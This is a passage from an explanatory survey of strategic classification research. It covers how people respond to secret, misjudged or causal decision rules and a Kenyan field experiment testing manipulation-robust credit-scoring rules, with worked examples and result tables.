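In the same data, when applicants had seen few examples, the secret rule denied loans to about half of those who deserved one and would have got it under the public rule. Prosper also recorded who knew whom, so Ghalme and colleagues could let each simulated user learn from contacts up to two steps away. One user deserved a loan on the features she started with, but nearly all her contacts had failed to get one. Her estimate of the rule was so far off that she changed her features for the worse and lost the loan.

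These results do not show that secrecy is bad in general. The price of opacity compares two ways of using a classifier built for informed applicants. The lender in the example would do much better with a different classifier if it knew what applicants believed. If secrecy stopped everyone from responding, a threshold of 0.5 would give an error of 15.9%, the same as the best public rule. Ghalme and colleagues also analyse a case they consider less realistic, in which the lender knows how applicants will estimate any classifier it chooses. This lender can learn a nearly best classifier from examples, much as in the standard model. Their main point is close to Lucas's argument for announcing policy.

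The applicants in these experiments also trust their estimates completely. Someone who knew that 1.49 was a guess from thirty examples would probably add a margin, and the table above shows how much difference that makes. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) models people who see a noisy signal of the rule, where one group can change its features more easily than another. It compares naive agents, who take the signal at face value, with Bayesian agents, who combine it with their prior beliefs and so discount a signal they know to be poor. As the noise grows, the gap in well-being between the two groups can grow without limit if people are naive, but it stays bounded if they are Bayesian. With naive agents, the group that can change more easily can even suffer more. How much secrecy hurts people, and which people it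 hurts, therefore depends on how they reason, which a lender's records do not show.

People may also learn different things from the people around them. In the model of Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues (2021), in *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning*, the decision-maker gives each person a score w · x, and members of each group see the features and scores of their peers. They can learn the weight of a feature only if it varies among the people they know. If no one in a group has any savings, nobody in it can tell from experience that savings count. The model assumes that people then put no effort into features they know nothing about. Their estimate is Πw, the part of w that lies in the directions in which their peers differ, and with a quadratic cost their response is

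x′ = x + A⁻¹Πw,

where the matrix A describes the group's costs.

Suppose the weights are (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) and costs are equal. A group that can learn about features 1 and 3 adds (2/3, 0, 1/3) to its features, and a group that can learn about features 2 and 3 adds (0, 2/3, 1/3). The same rule moves the two groups in different directions, and a forecast based on the standard model would be wrong for both. Bechavod and colleagues tested this on two public datasets. They split people by age, education, marital status or country, and assumed that each group could learn only the five directions in which its members varied most. In the Adult dataset of incomes, the distance between the two groups' estimates of the rule was three times as large when they split people by country as when they split them by age. The study didn't ask borrowers or workers what they believed, so these are differences between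 the groups' data, not their opinions.

When rules change over time, an applicant who can't see the present rule may still know the previous ones. For example, universities in some countries publish the past year's cut-off scores. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study applicants who arrive one at a time and respond to a weighted average of all past classifiers, with the weight shrinking by a factor δ for each step back in time. The worst-case number of mistakes can be 1/(1 − δ) times as high as when the decision-maker announces each classifier, which is 10 times as high if δ is 0.9. In other cases it is k times as high, where k is the largest number of different starting points from which people can reach the same features.

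The factor of k appears even with a public classifier if people who can't get in sometimes change their features anyway. In the standard model, rejected applicants have not changed their features, so the decision-maker sees their true features and can learn from a mistaken rejection. If rejected applicants may also have changed theirs, the recorded features could belong to any of k kinds of people. Both results concern the worst possible sequence of applicants, methods that use no randomness, and cases where some classifier would make no mistakes, so they are not estimates of how many mistakes a university would make in practice.

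A decision-maker can also reveal part of the rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, by Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, assumes that people share a belief about which classifiers are likely. The decision-maker can then release true but incomplete information, chosen to make the classifier as accurate as possible once people respond. This requires the decision-maker to know what people believed beforehand.

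### Misjudged weights

People can also misread a rule that is in front of them. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, suppose that a firm publishes the weights of its features, which add up to 1, and that people misjudge them. Their main example of such a bias comes from research on gambling, where people tend to overrate small probabilities and underrate large ones. The economist Drazen Prelec described this with the function

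p(z) = exp(−(−ln z)^a),

where a = 1 means no bias and smaller values mean more. Ebrahimi and colleagues apply it to weights instead of probabilities. If the most important feature has weight z, people treat it as p(z), and the other features seem more important than they are.

The lender from the earlier example accepts applicants with 3 × payment record + 4 × savings ≥ 62, and applicants move if the line is less than 3 away. As shares of their total, the weights are 0.43 and 0.57. With a = 0.64, applicants perceive both as about 0.50. Suppose three applicants each have a score of 50. Each is 2.4 from the line, so the standard model predicts that all three will move and be accepted.

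- The applicant at (6, 8) moves to (7.8, 9.9) and has a score of 63. They get in, but spend 2.6 instead of 2.4.
- The applicant at (10, 5) believes the line is only 1.9 away. They move to (11.4, 6.4), have a score of 59.6, and do not get in.
- The applicant at (2, 11) believes the line is 3.3 away, and gives up.

Other applicants would do nothing because they wrongly believe they already qualify, or would work to get a loan they would have received anyway. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that the same kinds of mistake occur under Euclidean, quadratic and feature-by-feature cost functions.

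A firm can gain or lose when people are bad at gaming its classifier, depending on whether those who fall short are mostly unqualified or qualified. In the one-score example with a threshold of 1.5, about four in five of the people who move are qualified, so the firm loses when they fall short. With a threshold of 0.5, about four in five are unqualified, and the same mistakes cut the firm's error from 42.1% to 15.9%. Ebrahimi and colleagues also construct a case in which a firm knows about the bias, chooses its classifier accordingly, and still does worse than it would with fully rational applicants.

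They then tested whether people misjudge weights. In September 2024 they recruited 100 people through Prolific, an online platform for research studies, using education and gender quotas to match the US population. Each participant advised a family member on how to divide ten hours of preparation for a college application. A bar graph showed the true weight of each part of the application in an AI system's prediction. Each of the first four hours spent on a part raised its score by 5 points, each of the next four by 2.5 points, and each further hour by 1 point. The researchers randomly assigned each participant an application with two or four parts, whose weights were either similar or very different.

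| Condition | Participants | Gave an optimal answer | Put all hours into one part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parts, similar weights | 27 | 21 | 0 |
| Four parts, similar weights | 25 | 14 | 1 |
| Two parts, different weights | 24 | 5 | 3 |
| Four parts, different weights | 24 | 1 | 1 |

With two parts of different weights, the best plan was to spend eight hours on the résumé and two on the cover letter, but participants spent an average of 2.1 hours too few on the résumé. With four parts, they spent an average of 4.1 hours too few on the interview, which mattered most, and about 1.8 hours on the LinkedIn profile, although the best plan was to spend none there. Of the 24 people in the four-part condition, 18 spent some time on the profile.

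Ebrahimi and colleagues estimate the bias by working out what a person must believe to make this mistake. After four hours on the résumé, another hour there adds 2.5 points and an hour on the cover letter adds 5. Switching at that point makes sense only to someone who thinks the résumé counts less than twice as much as the cover letter. If Prelec's function describes the mistake, a is at most 0.64 for the people who made it with two parts, and at most 0.55 with four. These are upper limits, so the bias could be stronger.

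But the answers also fit other explanations. People may like to do a bit of everything, as Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss the LinkedIn profile. In the conditions with similar weights, everyone whose answer was not optimal gave too many hours to the résumé, which started with the lowest score, and a misjudged weight can't explain that. The explanations lead to different forecasts. If people misjudge weights, a clearer graph might help, and the bias would shrink as the weights became more equal. If people want to leave nothing out, a rule with more features will always draw effort into the unimportant ones. The study is good evidence that people spread their effort more than the standard model predicts. But the task had no cut-off and participants were planning for somebody else, so it doesn't show how many applicants would fall short of a real threshold.

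### Loss aversion, reference points and long shots

Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, build a broader model of biased agents on prospect theory, the account of risky choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Agents in this model do not see the classifier. From past outcomes they form a belief p about their chance of acceptance after a change, and they choose the features z that maximise

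w(p)(1 − r)^α − κ w(1 − p) r^β − κλ c(x, z)^β.

The function w gives small chances too much weight and large ones too little. The number r, between 0 and 1, is the person's rough idea of how close they already are to acceptance, which they use as a reference point. A person with a high r has little to gain from acceptance and much to lose from rejection. The constant κ, set at 2.25, makes losses count for more than gains. Effort counts as a loss, scaled by λ. The constants α and β, set at 0.8 and 0.7, dampen large amounts.

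Suppose that λ is 1, and that a person is sure to fail if they stay and sure to succeed if they move. Someone with r = 0, who considers themselves hopeless, will move if the cost is at most 0.31. The limit rises to 0.76 for someone with r = 0.4 and 0.97 for someone with r = 0.8. A rational agent who valued acceptance at 1 would accept a cost of up to 1 wherever they started. In the biased population, people near the threshold therefore respond almost as the standard model predicts, while those further away have largely given up.

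Lv and colleagues prove that a classifier trained for rational agents has an error above zero when it is used on biased ones. This result is weaker than it sounds because it assumes that at least a fixed share of the biased people near the boundary are on the wrong side of it, which already means that the classifier makes errors. Most classifiers also have a positive error when agents are perfectly rational, as in our example, where the error is 15.9%.

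Two further results describe when bias makes the error larger than it would be with rational agents. Over-defence happens when the decision-maker raises the threshold to guard against gaming that never occurs, and so rejects qualified people, as with the threshold of 1.5 when half the population never reacts. Under-defence happens when people change more than the classifier allows for, and unqualified people are accepted. Both proofs require the effect to be large enough relative to the errors the classifier was already making.

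Their training method works like the strategic training described earlier, but replaces each person's best response with the biased response. They tested it on five public datasets and one artificial dataset. When the simulated agents were biased, it was 9 to 13 percentage points more accurate than training for rational agents. On the Adult data, for example, accuracy was 81.5% instead of 72.4%. When one agent in five was rational and the rest were biased, the gain was 4 to 9 points. When all the agents were rational, its accuracy ranged from 3.2 points lower to 1.0 point higher.

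The researchers used the same theory to create the biased agents and the method that anticipates them, so these gains show how much it helps to know people's biases, not that real applicants have them. The exact form of the theory seems to matter little, since leaving out any one of the three biases reduced accuracy by only 1.1 to 1.5 points, from 78.9%, and moderate changes to the constants had little effect. The researchers did not vary the assumption that most people have these biases to roughly the same degree. To fit the constants to its own applicants, a lender would need to know their features both before and after they responded.

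Some applicants may now let a language model decide how they respond to a classifier. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) simulated people with varied profiles who followed the advice of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 in five settings, including hiring, loans and school admissions. The language models did not have access to the decision rule, but their advice still raised people's scores and qualifications. Across the population, the improvement was similar to or greater than what the standard model predicts. For individuals, the language models recommended spreading effort over more features than a best response would, much as the participants in the study of college applications did. The standard model could therefore predict fairly well how many such applicants would be accepted, but it would predict less accurately which features each of them would change.

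## When people change the outcome as well as the features

The forecasts so far change people's features but keep their true labels fixed, as in Hardt and colleagues' model. This is right for parents who buy books that nobody reads. But Podimata points out that a borrower who pays off old debt to raise a credit score does become more creditworthy. A lender that keeps the old label will then predict the borrower's new features correctly but get their chance of repaying wrong.

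### The same move as gaming and as improvement

In the earlier worked example, qualified people score around 1, unqualified people score around 0, and anyone will raise their score by up to 1 point to be accepted. With a threshold of 0.8, the error is 20.0% if nobody reacts, and most of the mistakes are rejections of qualified people. If people play best responses, everyone who starts between −0.2 and 0.8 moves to 0.8. They make up 46.9% of the population, and nearly two thirds of them are unqualified.

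If people move by gaming the classifier, their labels don't change. The classifier now accepts unqualified movers who make up 30.0% of the population, and its error rises to 33.2%.

Now suppose the classifier, the costs and the new scores are the same as before, but the score measures something that itself makes people qualified, so those who move to 0.8 become as likely to be qualified as those who started there. The share of qualified people at score x was originally 1/(1 + e^(2 − 4x)), which is 76.9% at 0.8. Only 23.1% of the movers are therefore unqualified after moving. They make up 10.8% of the population, and the error falls to 14.0%.

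| Threshold | Error if nobody reacts | Error if people game | Error if people improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.9% | 42.1% | 29.0% |
| 0.8 | 20.0% | 33.2% | 14.0% |
| 1.2 | 33.2% | 20.0% | 5.8% |
| 1.5 | 42.1% | 15.9% | 8.8% |

The best threshold is still 0.5 if nobody reacts and 1.5 if people game the classifier, but it is about 1.2 if they improve. A decision-maker who expects improvement and sets 1.2 forecasts an error of 5.8%, but the error is 20.0% if people are only gaming. A decision-maker who expects gaming and sets 1.5 forecasts 15.9%, but the error is 8.8% if people improve. Both forecasts are badly off, but each threshold gives an error only three or four percentage points higher than the best threshold would.

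### Two kinds of shift

A distribution of features and labels has two parts: how common each set of features is, and how often people with those features are qualified. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, work out which part shifts when people respond to a classifier. They divide features into causal ones, which affect the outcome, and correlative ones, which are only correlated with a hidden cause of the outcome. For example, the number of books in a home is correlative if the parents' interest in reading, not the books, helps the child.

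If a classifier uses only correlative features, both the distribution of features and the probability of the outcome given those features shift. In the example, the share of qualified people at a score of 0.8 drops from 76.9% to 35.9% because so many unqualified people move to that score. But people who move keep their labels, so a decision-maker who knows how people respond can calculate the new share from the base distribution.

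If the classifier uses only causal features, and the hidden causes are independent of them, the distribution of features shifts but the probability of being qualified given those features does not. People with a score of 0.8 are still qualified 76.9% of the time. But people may move to feature values for which the decision-maker has little data. For example, a lender that asks for more savings than any past applicant had has no data on how often such applicants repay.

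When people have both causal and correlative features, their new label depends on their new causal features and their unchanged hidden traits. The decision-maker sees only the new values of the correlative features, which are a weaker indicator of those traits than the original values. Horowitz and Rosenfeld's method first estimates the outcome from the original data, using the original correlative features as a stand-in for the hidden traits. It then deploys a series of classifiers and learns from the outcomes of people who have responded to them.

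The researchers tested the method on spam and card fraud data, with simulated responses and labels. In the spam test, they altered one causal feature so that increasing it helped within the range of the original data and harmed beyond it. A classifier trained only to resist gaming had a predicted accuracy of 91.2% but reached 84.0%, because it caused 7.2% of people to change from a positive true label to a negative one. The new method reached 92.4%. On the card data, it reached 86.6%, against 78.4% for the classifier trained only to resist gaming. The researchers designed the simulations to have the structure that the method assumes, though its accuracy declined only gradually when they gave it the wrong type for some features.

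### Assuming that outcomes follow features

A simpler approach is to assume that the old relation between features and outcomes still holds after people move. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, study linear classifiers under this assumption and two others:

- The chance of a good outcome depends on a weighted sum of the features, with no negative weights, and never falls as the sum rises.
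- Raising each feature has a constant cost per unit, and lowering a feature is free.

In that case, people who respond raise only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, as in the earlier lending example, and stop at the boundary. Since they never lower a feature, their chance of a good outcome can't fall.

A decision-maker who knows the exact relation can learn a nearly best linear classifier from past examples. With n examples and d features, the gap between its error and the best linear classifier's shrinks roughly like √(d/n), so twice as many features require about twice as many examples to keep the same gap. If the decision-maker has to estimate the relation, the bound on the error gains a term proportional to the estimate's largest mistake at any point people could move to. Collecting more examples to train the classifier does not reduce this term.

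Shrivastava and colleagues also compare two classifiers that ignore improvement. One is the best if nobody reacts, and the other is the best against gaming. They prove that when people do improve, the second is never less accurate than the first. The example shows why, with thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5:

- Both classifiers reject people who start below −0.5.
- People who start between −0.5 and 0.5 can reach only the lower threshold. Half of them are qualified once they get there, so accepting them is wrong half the time. The higher threshold rejects them, which is wrong less than half the time.
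- The lower threshold accepts people who start between 0.5 and 1.5 as they are. The higher one accepts them after they have moved to 1.5, where 98% are qualified.
- Both accept people who start above 1.5.

The paper therefore recommends the classifier built for gaming when the relation between features and outcomes is hard to learn.

In simulations on real datasets, the ordinary classifier had an error of 38.9% on home-equity credit data, compared with 32.5% for the one trained against gaming and 22.0% for the one trained for improvement. On census income data, the three errors were 40.6%, 19.5% and 6.4%. But on law school data, the classifier trained against gaming had an error of 30.1%, far worse than the ordinary one's 5.3%. The theorem is about the best possible classifier of each kind, and a trained one can perform much worse.

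The weak point is the assumption that the old relation between features and outcome still holds after people change their features. A school that estimated this relation from its records would predict that buying 50 books makes a child a better pupil. The school could not detect this error from the estimate, because the records describe families who had the books for other reasons. Shrivastava and colleagues leave models that separate gaming from improvement to future work.

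### Using only the causes

If the decision-maker knows which features cause the outcome, it can ignore the others. Suppose a borrower repays if their income score plus a hidden trait, which is either 0 or 1, is at least 2. Among borrowers with scores between 1 and 2, only those with the trait repay. Suppose also that the lender requires a score of 2 and that people are willing to raise their scores by up to 1.5. Everyone who starts above 0.5 reaches 2 and repays. Everyone who starts below 0.5 stays there, and would have defaulted if given a loan. The lender makes no mistakes, and would still make none if people were willing to raise their scores further.

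*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a classifier exists whenever the ambiguous region is limited and leaving it is not too hard for people. If the lender also rewarded a feature that merely correlates with the hidden trait, people could work on that feature instead and would still default.

When the outcome is uncertain for every combination of features, no classifier can avoid all mistakes. For this case, Góis and colleagues compare classifiers trained on past data by their cross-entropy loss, a penalty that can become arbitrarily large for confident wrong predictions. However people change their features, the loss stays bounded for a classifier that uses only the causes of the outcome, but it can grow without limit for one that uses every feature. The classifier that uses every feature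 may still do better if people change little, because the other features contain useful information.

A classifier that is too strict can be safer than one that is too lenient. In *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025), people can move to any accepted point within a fixed set, and their new label depends on where they end up. The model assumes the worst case, in which people move to an accepted point where they are unqualified whenever one is within reach. One wrongly accepted point can therefore attract many people, while wrongly rejecting a point does no harm if the people there can move to a better one. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) shows that the best classifier can still be learned when a limited share of the labels are wrong.

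Applicants must do more to meet a strict rule, and Góis and colleagues consider whether they can still gain from it. Alignment, as they define it, means that the people being classified are no worse off on average when an institution switches from a classifier that ignores their responses to one that anticipates them. Each person gains δ from acceptance, bears the cost of any changes, and loses δ₂ if accepted but later found to be unqualified. A borrower who defaults on a mortgage, for example, may lose the house.

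If δ₂ is zero, people lose on average from the switch, because the new classifier accepts fewer of them. If it is large enough, they can gain. Suppose that acceptance is worth 10 and that the stricter rule affects 100 applicants as follows:

- 20 who would have gamed their way in now improve and are accepted.
- 10 unqualified people who would have got in are now rejected.
- 5 who would have been accepted and qualified are now rejected.
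- The extra effort of all applicants costs 60 in total.

The losses are 60 + 10 × 15 = 210, and 30 people avoid being accepted while unqualified, so the switch benefits people on average if δ₂ is more than 210/30 = 7. δ₂ can be smaller than the gain from acceptance, as Góis and colleagues also find in one of their examples. The theory doesn't establish whether real borrowers lose this much by defaulting, which would have to be measured. Horowitz and Rosenfeld's card-fraud test did not count such losses. In that test, people's average benefit after costs was 0.25 under ordinary training and −0.48 under the method that anticipated changes in outcomes.

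Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, derive guarantees for a decision-maker who doesn't know how people will respond. In their example, an insurer prices policies by a car's safety features and its colour. If some colours lower the premium, drivers can choose one of them without having fewer accidents. Predictions based on the direct causes of accidents avoid this problem, and the insurer can also use effects of the outcome that drivers can't manipulate. But the guarantees require either a known causal graph (a diagram of which variables affect which) or data from several different environments. They also don't cover the learning problem that arises when people move outside the range of the data.

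### Rewarding the useful kind of effort

Often the decision-maker can't observe a cause directly, only measures that people can raise in several ways. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) gives the example of a teacher who sees a test score and a homework score. The student has a fixed amount of time. An hour of study adds 2 points to each score, an hour of cheating on the test adds 3 to the test score, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 to the homework score.

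Cheating raises the test score fastest, and copying raises the homework score fastest, but the teacher can still make studying the best choice. If the test counts for a share t of the grade, an hour of studying adds 2 to the grade whatever t is, while an hour of cheating adds 3t and an hour of copying adds 3(1 − t). Studying therefore adds the most when t is between one third and two thirds.

Now suppose that an hour of study adds only 1.2 points to each score. The student can get the same scores from 0.4 hours of cheating and 0.4 hours of copying, which leaves 12 minutes of the hour unused. As long as higher scores lead to a better grade, the student will do better without studying, however the teacher combines the scores.

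Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that some grading rule can encourage the desired effort unless other activities can replace it in less time without lowering any score. They also prove that a weighted sum of the scores, with fixed weights, can encourage any pattern of effort that a more complicated rule can. Whether a pattern can be encouraged depends only on how fast each activity raises each score, not on how much time the student has.

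The teacher needs to know these rates and which activities are useful. In a classroom, it is fairly clear which activities are useful, but a lender may not know whether having a savings account makes people more careful with money or whether careful people are more likely to open one.

### Why past records seldom show what causes what

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define improvement as the average label after people respond to a classifier minus the average label before. They say the classifier encourages improvement if this difference is positive, and gaming otherwise. Calculating the difference requires knowing what people's labels would be if they changed their features, and data from before they change doesn't contain this.

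Their example is a software company that considers applicants' contributions to open-source projects. Perhaps contributing makes people more skilled, or perhaps skilled people contribute more. Suppose we measure skill and contributions so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the correlation between them is 0.5. If both follow bell curves, the same data could come from

skill = 0.5 × contributions + noise

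or from

contributions = 0.5 × skill + noise.

Suppose the company's rule leads everyone to raise their contributions by 1. Average skill rises by 0.5 in the first case and doesn't change in the second. More data from before the rule cannot show which case is true, because both produce exactly the same distribution.

Miller and colleagues turn this into a general argument. Imagine a procedure that takes past data and a cost function, and either returns a classifier that encourages improvement or reports that none exists. The procedure could then find the direction of cause between any two variables that are known to be directly linked:

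1. Treat skill as the label and contributions as a feature.
2. Choose a cost function under which changing contributions is free and changing anything else costs more than it could be worth.
3. If contributions cause skill, some change in contributions raises average skill, and a classifier that rewards exactly this change exists. The procedure must return a classifier.
4. If skill causes contributions, no change in contributions affects skill, so the procedure must report that no such classifier exists.
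5. The answer therefore reveals the direction. Repeating this for every link gives the direction of them all.

Past data alone can't generally settle these directions, so no procedure can reliably find good incentives from past data and costs alone. The third step assumes that whenever one variable causes another, some change in the first raises the second on average. This holds for a broad class of models in which each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. Miller and colleagues stress that the result is not a computational barrier. The problem may be easy with causal knowledge or experiments.

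The cost function in the paper by Milli and colleagues has the same problem. It assigns a cost only to changes that make a good outcome more likely, so constructing it correctly requires knowing which features are causes.

To predict whether people will improve, a forecaster needs to know both which features cause the outcome and how hard it is to make different changes. An exam score doesn't cause knowledge, but a rule based on it encourages learning if studying is the easiest way to raise the score. Miller and colleagues construct a similar case, in which a classifier uses only an effect of the outcome and still encourages improvement, because changing the cause and the effect together is easier than changing the effect alone.

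### Learning the effects by publishing rules

A decision-maker can learn how people's changes affect outcomes by letting them respond to a rule. In *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020) treat each published rule as an experiment. They study scores rather than accept-or-reject decisions, and assume that each outcome is a weighted sum of features plus noise. Their model allows hidden features and actions that change several features at once.

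In an example from Shavit and colleagues, a car insurer sees whether customers own their car, drive a minivan or have a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively they drive. Having a motorcycle licence lowers accident costs by 1, as does each unit of defensive driving. Buying a new car raises defensive driving by 2 units, and learning to ride a motorcycle lowers it by 2. Minivan drivers tend to be careful, but buying a minivan doesn't change how someone drives.

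The insurer has three possible aims here, and they conflict:

- To encourage safer driving, it should reward car ownership.
- To predict accidents, it may want to use minivans, because they indicate careful drivers.
- To estimate direct effects correctly, it should give weight to the motorcycle licence, although rewarding it leads to more accidents.

To find the rule that makes people safest, the insurer records the average outcome when no feature is rewarded. Then, for each visible feature, it publishes a rule that rewards only that feature and compares the average outcome with that first average. In the example, rewarding car ownership improves the average outcome by 2, rewarding minivans has no effect, and rewarding the licence worsens it by 1. The best rule therefore weights these features in the proportions 2, 0 and −1, penalising the licence even though the licence itself lowers accident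 costs. The insurer doesn't need to observe defensive driving or know what actions people took.

With d visible features, this takes d + 1 rules, which the insurer can try at the same time on separate groups of customers. *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (2021) similarly uses published assessment rules as instruments, which change people's features and affect their outcomes only through those features. Comparing people who faced different rules can therefore reveal what the features cause.

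Both approaches require real people to respond to real rules. Shavit and colleagues say that their experiments substantially reduce accuracy while they run. Their method assumes that new people arrive in each round and that the cost of effort grows with the square of its amount. They recommend it where outcomes are known soon after decisions, as with short-term creditworthiness. An employer who wanted to predict long-term professional success would have to wait years to see the results of each rule.

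## Measuring costs in advance and testing the forecast on people

Most of the tests described so far used simulated people whose costs the researchers had chosen. To forecast how real people will respond, a decision-maker has to measure what it costs them to change, then check the forecast against what they do. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) did both in a large field experiment in Kenya, reported in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. They know of no earlier study that tested a strategy-robust rule on people with a real incentive to game it.

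### An experiment modelled on digital credit

Digital lenders in Kenya feed data from applicants' phones into credit-scoring models to decide how much to lend. In 2018, about 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. People have learned to game these scores. Björkegren and colleagues cite a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

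Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people directly. Working with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, they recruited 1,557 adults with smartphones and installed an app that recorded over 1,000 features of how each person used their phone, such as calls, texts, battery level and location. Each week the app offered a "challenge", and people received their earnings as mobile money. There were three kinds of week:

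- In control weeks, people received a flat payment whatever they did.
- In simple challenges, the app paid for one behaviour, for example 3 Kenyan shillings for each text sent after 6 pm. A shilling was worth about one US cent. The researchers drew the rate at random from six values, two of which were negative, so that some people lost money for each text or call.
- In complex challenges, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they were, say, a high earner.

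The details are in an online appendix by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026). The first 19 weeks were either control weeks or had simple challenges, and the last eight had complex challenges. People had to accept a challenge before they saw what it was, so they couldn't take part only in the weeks that suited them. But some dropped out, and about 970 were still active in January 2020.

In the complex challenges, the app set payments with a linear rule, α + β · x, where x is the person's behaviour that week and β lists the payment per unit of each behaviour. The researchers wanted the payment to match a label y, such as the person's income rescaled to 0–1,000 shillings. Within the caps, each extra text or call changed the payment a little, with no cut-off. The experiment is therefore more like a lender setting the size of a loan than one accepting or rejecting applicants, and it can't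 test for the spike and empty band that the standard model predicts at a threshold.

The model assumes quadratic costs. Someone whose natural behaviour is x and who shows x′ instead bears a cost of

½ (x′ − x)ᵀ C (x′ − x),

where C is a matrix of costs. For a single behaviour, d extra units earn βd and cost ½cd². The last unit is just worth the effort when β = cd, so the person adds β/c units. With several behaviours, the response is

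x′ = x + C⁻¹β.

This is the same kind of response as in the score-based method described earlier, where everyone moves by the same amount wherever they start.

### From payments to costs

Björkegren and colleagues first estimated each person's natural behaviour from their control weeks, allowing for weeks in which everybody called or texted more than usual. They then measured how much the person's behaviour differed from this estimate when the app paid for it. Because they had assigned the payments at random, people who received a high rate did not differ systematically from people who received a low one. The average change in behaviour for each cent in the payment rate therefore estimates 1/c. If people send 29 more texts a week when each text earns one cent, c is 1/29, or about 0.035.

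The table gives some of the estimates, with the response they imply for a typical person.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost c | Extra units per week if each earns 1 cent |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Getting a text from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |
| Using a WhatsApp-type app on one more day | 35.4 | 0.03 |
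| Adding a second to the average evening call | 19,761 | 0.00005 |

Texts are easy to change and calls are harder. Incoming calls, which depend on somebody else, have higher costs than outgoing ones. Patterns are harder to change than totals. For example, the cost for the day-to-day variation in a person's evening texts is 92. The highest estimate is about 184 billion, for spending one more percentage point of one's time within half a kilometre of the Busara office. That number isn't meant literally, because the estimation method includes a penalty that pushes weak responses towards zero and so their costs towards infinity. A cost in the millions or billions means that the researchers detected no clear response.

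People also differ in how easily they can change their behaviour. The model divides each person's costs by their gaming ability, γ. People who described their technical skills as advanced found it about 9% easier to change their behaviour, and a person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as one at the 10th.

The appendix tests two assumptions behind these numbers. The first, which follows from quadratic costs, is that doubling the payment doubles the response. This was roughly true across 179,475 observations, although people reacted less to losing money than to earning it. The second is that if a behaviour is twice as easy to change on average, people also differ twice as much in how far they change it. This was also approximately true.

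A third assumption, that paying for one behaviour does not change another, is weaker. For example, people who earned money for missed incoming calls also sent about four more texts for each cent of the payment, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. The model could include such effects, but about 95% of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the researchers set all of them to zero. Even the direct effects were hard to measure individually. Without the model's structure, the estimated response to one cent per text was 24.5 extra texts, with a standard error of 16. The researchers had to test the direct effects together to show clearly that people had responded.

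### Choosing a rule that allows for the response

With estimates of natural behaviour and costs, the researchers could train a strategy-robust rule before anyone had faced it. They chose α and β to minimise the average of

[y − α − β · (x + C⁻¹β)]²,

plus a penalty on large weights. The ordinary rule minimises the same expression without the term C⁻¹β. It is a LASSO, a common form of linear regression whose penalty drives weak weights to zero. The researchers set the penalty so that neither rule used more than three behaviours, because people had to be able to read the rule on a small screen.

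If everybody had the same gaming ability γ, anticipating the response would be easy. Suppose the rule pays 2 cents per text. A person with a γ of 1 adds 2/0.035 = 57 texts and earns an extra $1.14. If everyone does this, the decision-maker can lower the constant α by $1.14 and pay everyone the intended amount. But a person with a γ of 2 adds 114 texts and earns an extra $2.29, so two people with the same natural behaviour receive payments that differ by $1.14. Changing α can't correct this difference, because the decision-maker doesn't know who has the higher ability.

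If the rule pays 1 cent per text, the difference is only 29 cents. Halving the weight cuts the difference to a quarter, because people send half as many extra texts and earn half as much for each. The robust rule therefore puts less weight on behaviours that are easy to change, but doesn't necessarily drop them, since a small weight still captures some information.

The rules for predicting income show this, in cents per text or call:

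| Behaviour | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts, sent or received | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.625 | 0.542 |

High earners made more calls and sent fewer texts. Both rules use this fact, but the robust rule relies much less on texts and only slightly less on calls.

Differences in gaming ability can also help the decision-maker if they are related to the label. In one of the appendix simulations, people who deserved higher payments also found it easier to change their behaviour. The ordinary rule's average squared error was 24.6 if nobody reacted and 20.5 if people gamed it. The robust rule, which accounts for gaming, had an error of 10.4 because gaming was a sign of who deserved more. In the simulation where deserving people found gaming harder, the ordinary rule's error rose from 24.6 to 80.1, and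 the robust rule's was 29.5. In the Kenyan estimates, only differences in technical skill can help in this way, since the model treats all other differences in ability as random.

### Secret and disclosed rules

In the complex challenges, the researchers randomly assigned people to a target, such as income, intelligence, marital status or technical skills. They also randomised whether people faced the ordinary or the robust rule, and whether that rule was secret or disclosed. When the rule was secret, people learned only the target and the maximum reward. When it was disclosed, they also saw it in plain words, such as 5 shillings for every 10 calls, and could use a calculator to see how much different behaviour would pay.

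The table shows the results averaged over all targets, with the forecasts from the August 2026 appendix. The error is the root mean squared error in dollars, which measures the typical gap between what the rule paid a person and what the researchers wanted to pay them, giving large gaps more weight.

| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast if nobody reacts | 3.66 | 3.73 |
| Forecast if people know the rule | 7.81 | 4.03 |
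| Actual error, rule secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
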